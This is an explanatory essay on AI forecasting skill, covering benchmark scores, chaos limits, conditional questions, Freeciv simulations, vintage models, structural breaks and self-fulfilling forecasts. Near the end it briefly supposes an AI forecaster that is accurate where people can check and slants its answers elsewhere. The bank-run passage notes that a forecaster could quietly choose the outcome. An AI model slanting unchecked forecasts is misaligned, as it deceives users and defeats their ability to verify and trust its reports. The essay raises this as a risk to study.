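Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. On the 57 market questions with known answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, against 0.100 for the market. Chance could explain both results, though each would look convincing alone. About 90 entries could plausibly have had no advantage or disadvantage, and about two of those would look convincingly better than the market by chance. Dominus gives these two somewhat more weight because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

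The superforecasters had seen the market price too, so the objection doesn't overturn the finding that the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters. But it's still unclear whether most AI forecasts add much to the information in market prices. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market and, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market prices.

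Trading profits are some evidence that AI systems can forecast well. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat it, because his system had already taken the easy money. People who lose money this way are less likely to talk about it, so such stories can't show how well a typical system does.

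### How much better could forecasts get?

The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect institutions to set the pace of AI's effects, predict that AI will be unable to meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams with simple tools. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they propose that chance in the events themselves gives forecasting a high "irreducible error", and that people are already near the limit of accuracy.

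The Brier score shows what they mean. If the best available evidence gives an event a chance of $q$ and a forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If $q$ is 70 percent, someone who says 60 percent can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21. But better evidence can change the first term by moving $q$ closer to 0 or 1. A forecaster who could read both parties' private polling would face less uncertainty than one who couldn't.

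The 2026 results don't yet test this prediction, because AI systems would have to reach the human level first whether they were going to level off near the human limit or go far beyond it. A fair test needs geopolitical questions and teams of trained people, and neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus Cup included such teams. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan, calls their predictions about forecasting and persuasion falsified or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting.

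Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* looks for evidence of how close people are to the limit of forecasting accuracy. Daniel Reeves, who thinks they may be close, co-wrote a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 percent on American football and 6 percent on film revenue. Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues try to keep matches even, which leaves little for anyone to predict. In the sports data, the best forecasts improved on the Brier score from always saying 50 percent by 0.04. On Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, professional forecasters improved on it by 0.13.

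Alexander then makes rough estimates based on how much skill has improved in chess and in forecasting itself. If good human forecasters have left a market at 50 percent and the event is going to happen, the best possible AI might on average give it a probability of 54 to 62 percent. For a calibrated forecaster, that would mean a Brier score of 0.23 to 0.19 on such questions, compared with the market's 0.25, so most of the uncertainty would remain even with the largest gain.

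Greater intelligence also can't remove the limit set by chaos, the rapid growth of small measurement errors that makes the weather hard to forecast. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with a number that changes once a second:

$$x_t = x_{t-1}^2 - 1.9$$

If an initial error $\varepsilon$ grows at a rate $\lambda$ and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches $\Delta$, the forecast lasts for

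$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

In the paper's experiment, forecasts stayed useful for 49 seconds when the error was one ten-billionth of a metre, and for only 25 seconds longer when the error was a million times smaller.

The number always stays between −2 and 2, so we can forecast its range despite the chaos. Tetlock's nuclear specialists still had considerable skill when forecasting 25 years ahead, so the paper overstates the limits when it suggests that accurate forecasts of human events may be impossible beyond a few minutes, hours or days. It is more convincing when it argues that a small advantage can be enough. It estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than the opponent just 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games.

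### Conditional and causal questions

Most questions in ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup are about whether something will happen. People making decisions need to know what would happen if they acted, and there is much less evidence that AI systems can predict this. Astral Codex Ten reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

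Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a recession this year. The opposition wins the next election 80 percent of the time if there is a recession and 40 percent of the time if there isn't. Next year's economy is bad 70 percent of the time after a recession and 20 percent of the time otherwise, whoever wins. Then

$$P(\text{bad economy} \mid \text{opposition wins}) = \frac{0.5\times0.8\times0.7+0.5\times0.4\times0.2}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.4} \approx 0.53$$

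The same calculation gives about 0.33 if the government wins. Both forecasts are right, but the election has no effect on the economy. The recession causes both the change of government and the bad year that follows.

A forecaster can correct for this by making separate forecasts for a world with a recession and one without. Ten such yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a team of people. At $8 a forecast, an AI system could cover them for about $8,200. Choosing the factors is still difficult, and no published study shows how well the method works.

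### Replaying a world with one change

History happens only once, so nobody can observe what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. Researchers can save a game, change one thing, and run both versions.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) gave language models a report on the state of each of 11 games at turn 60. The models then answered 4,655 yes-or-no questions about the game 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether one civilisation would have more than 25 cities. The nine models that Lee and colleagues examined most closely had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns. The score rose to 0.287 at 150 turns, worse than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50 percent, and was 0.264 at 210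 turns. Measured against that baseline, the models' prediction horizon was somewhere between 30 and 150 turns.

The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their errors came from the forecasting. They were particularly bad at foreseeing disasters. They estimated an amount of money that each civilisation had only a 10 percent chance of falling below, but about half the civilisations had fallen below it by 180 to 210 turns.

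Lee and colleagues also made single changes to saved games, either giving a civilisation 500 gold or turning it into a republic. Being told about the change improved all nine models' forecasts of the altered game, by between 0.013 and 0.062 on average. But in one small trial, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 on the ordinary questions to 0.360 when the question specified the switch to a republic. With a dummy condition that changed nothing, the score was 0.165, so the wording alone did not cause the decline. The model seems to have struggled to work out the consequences of the switch.

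Freeciv is also a small example of a world with no human decision-makers, since computer players run all the civilisations. The models showed some skill at short-range forecasts of the game. But the computer players follow fixed rules that people wrote, so this is only weak evidence about how well models would forecast agents that learn and respond to one another. The models were also older than the best ones of late 2026 and had no scaffolds. Ten people who tried some of the questions did no better than they would have by giving every possible answer equal probability.

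### Models that know only the past

Testing a long-range forecast normally means waiting until the date it covers. Asking a current model to forecast from 1990 doesn't avoid the wait, because its training data includes what happened next. Researchers have therefore begun to train "vintage" models only on text from before a certain date. *Vintage Large Language Models* proposes training one on text up to 2019 and scoring its forecasts up to 2024, a period that includes the COVID-19 pandemic, which its training data would not cover.

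*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on nothing later than 1913. *Introducing talkie* describes a larger one with a cutoff at the end of 1930. Its makers measured the probability the model assigned to short descriptions of later events. This probability fell after the cutoff, particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The measure is only a rough guide to forecasting skill, since a model may assign a description a low probability because it contains unfamiliar words.

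Vintage models could eventually show how quickly an AI forecaster's skill fades over decades, but only when forecasting human history. A model from 1913 that forecast the next fifty years fairly well would have done so despite two world wars, but humans were in charge throughout that period.

### Would the skill survive a transition?

Language models learned most of what they know about politics and business from records of what people did. If their main advantage over human forecasters is finding and applying more base rates, they may lose it when patterns in human behaviour no longer hold. Developers also tune AI forecasters on past questions, which favours the instructions that worked best when people ran the world.

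The obvious reply is that developers can retrain the systems on newer data, and that a system with web search sees new events even before that. This works only if the new data count for enough. Suppose a system has learned from 100 past cases in which states retaliated 80 percent of the time, and machines now retaliate 30 percent of the time. If it gives every case equal weight, after $n$ new cases it will on average estimate

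$$\frac{100\times0.8+0.3n}{100+n}$$

After 20 new cases, the estimate is still 72 percent, and it takes 400 new cases to bring it down to 40 percent. A system could learn much faster by giving the old cases less weight, but it would have to detect the structural break first. For rare events such as wars, it would have as few new cases as human forecasters do.

AI forecasters share the field's poor record on AI progress, which may mean they handle this kind of change badly. Alexander asked experts at the institute whether an AI forecaster could be told to assume very fast AI progress and forecast other things on that basis. They said that it just raises its estimates on every question about AI, without really working out the implications. A forecaster of a machine-run world would have to work out those implications.

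Machine forecasters would have some advantages after a transition. They could read records produced at machine speed as they appeared, and could keep up with a faster world if their computing power grew along with it, as Soto's argument requires. The machines' owners would get most of the benefit.

### Forecasts that change what happens

Lawfare points out that governments and companies react to one another's moves, whereas the weather doesn't react to someone carrying an umbrella. Governments and companies can also react to a forecast, which may change the outcome. If an AI forecaster announces that a shortage is likely, buyers may stock up and cause it, or suppliers may prevent it.

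It might seem that a public forecast of this kind could never be right. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that it often can be. Let $f(p)$ be the chance that an event happens after a forecaster publicly gives it a probability of $p$. The announcement is correct if

$$f(p) = p$$

A value of $p$ for which $f(p)=p$ is called a fixed point. One always exists if $f$ is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the response. Because $f(p)$ is a probability, $f(0)$ is at least 0 and $f(1)$ is at most 1. The graph of $f$ therefore starts on or above the line $y=p$ and ends on or below it, so a continuous graph must meet the line somewhere.

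Suppose the chance of a shortage is

$$f(p) = 0.8 - 0.6p$$

If the forecaster announces zero, suppliers do nothing and the actual chance is 80 percent. If the forecaster announces 80 percent, suppliers respond and the chance falls to 32 percent, so the forecast is wrong. Announcing $p$ makes the actual chance $0.8-0.6p$, so the forecast is correct when $p = 0.8-0.6p$, which gives $p = 0.5$. At 50 percent, suppliers respond just enough to make the forecast correct.

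A forecaster who didn't know the formula could still find this value by trial and error if the situation came up often enough. Announcing 80 percent produces a rate of 32, announcing 32 produces about 61, and announcing 61 produces about 44. Each error is 60 percent as large as the one before.

The method fails when the response jumps. For example, agents might always prevent an event if the forecast is 50 percent or more, and otherwise let it happen. The true chance is then zero if the forecaster announces 50 percent or more and 100 percent if the forecaster announces anything lower, so no announcement is correct. The best possible Brier score is 0.25, from announcing exactly 50 percent. A forecaster who understood the agents perfectly could be right every time in private, but would do no better in public than someone who knew nothing.

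People differ in how worried they have to be before they act, so as a forecast rises, more of them respond and the total changes fairly smoothly. Copies of one program might all respond at the same threshold, so a transition to AI agents could make sudden jumps more common. A little randomness in the agents' behaviour would restore a fixed point, meaning a forecast that stays correct after the agents react to it, but that forecast would be about 50 percent and almost useless.

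Some events have more than one correct forecast because the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 5 percent chance of failing if the forecast is below 50 percent, and a 95 percent chance if it is higher, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 5 and 95 percent are then both correct, and both get an expected Brier score of 0.0475. The forecaster largely decides whether the bank fails, and nobody could tell from its score which forecast it chose. Harford quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz's warning that the only sure way to know where someone will be tomorrow is to put them there. The warning applies most strongly to systems that belong to very powerful companies.

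### Long-range forecasts and short-range checks

A person who relies on an AI forecaster can soon check its forecasts for next month, but may need those for 2050 much more. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge in forecasting years ahead, although good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

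Habits that improve short-range forecasts may harm long-range ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) gives the example of expecting change to be slower than people think, which is good advice for the next few months but may be bad for the next few decades. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes a similar problem among people who forecast AI. Some built excellent records by extending trends in AI's abilities, but their forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed, and Nardo expects politics and culture to matter more from now on.

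The game Freeciv allows a rough check on whether short-range skill carries over. Lee and colleagues compared how well 30 models did in the game and on ForecastBench's dataset questions about the real world. A correlation of 1 would mean both tests ranked the models in the same order.

| Turns ahead in the game | Correlation with real-world scores |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 0.43 |
| 90 | 0.33 |
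| 120 | 0.24 |
| 150 | 0.17 |
| 180 | 0.36 |
| 210 | 0.48 |

The real-world scores were a good guide to which models would forecast the near future of the game well, but a poor one at 90 to 150 turns. The correlation rose again beyond 150 turns, and the data don't show why. With only 30 models, some of this pattern may be chance.

A good short-range record can even favour the wrong forecaster. Suppose two AI systems differ only in their estimates of the chance of a structural break, which one puts at 1 percent a year and the other at 5 percent. They give probabilities of 99 and 95 percent that a pattern will hold for another year, but 82 and 36 percent that it will hold for 20 years. If the second system is right, there is still a 77 percent chance that no break happens in the first five years. In that case, the first system would score better in each of those years, and its user would have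 good reason to trust its forecast for the next 20.

Users can do some checking before the final outcome is known. They can test whether a system's forecasts are consistent; for example, an event can't be more likely to happen by 2035 than by 2040. They can break a long forecast into steps and score the early ones. They can also compare systems from different companies, though systems that learned from the same human records may all make the same mistakes. These checks would catch a careless system more easily than a capable one that was accurate wherever people could check and slanted its answers elsewhere.

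People also have to decide how to respond to unwelcome forecasts they can't check. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. Many people in his movement are working towards such a treaty. FutureSearch's system gave it a 1 percent chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2 percent. He decided that the question was probably outside the range where such systems are reliable, and admitted that he had rejected their forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.
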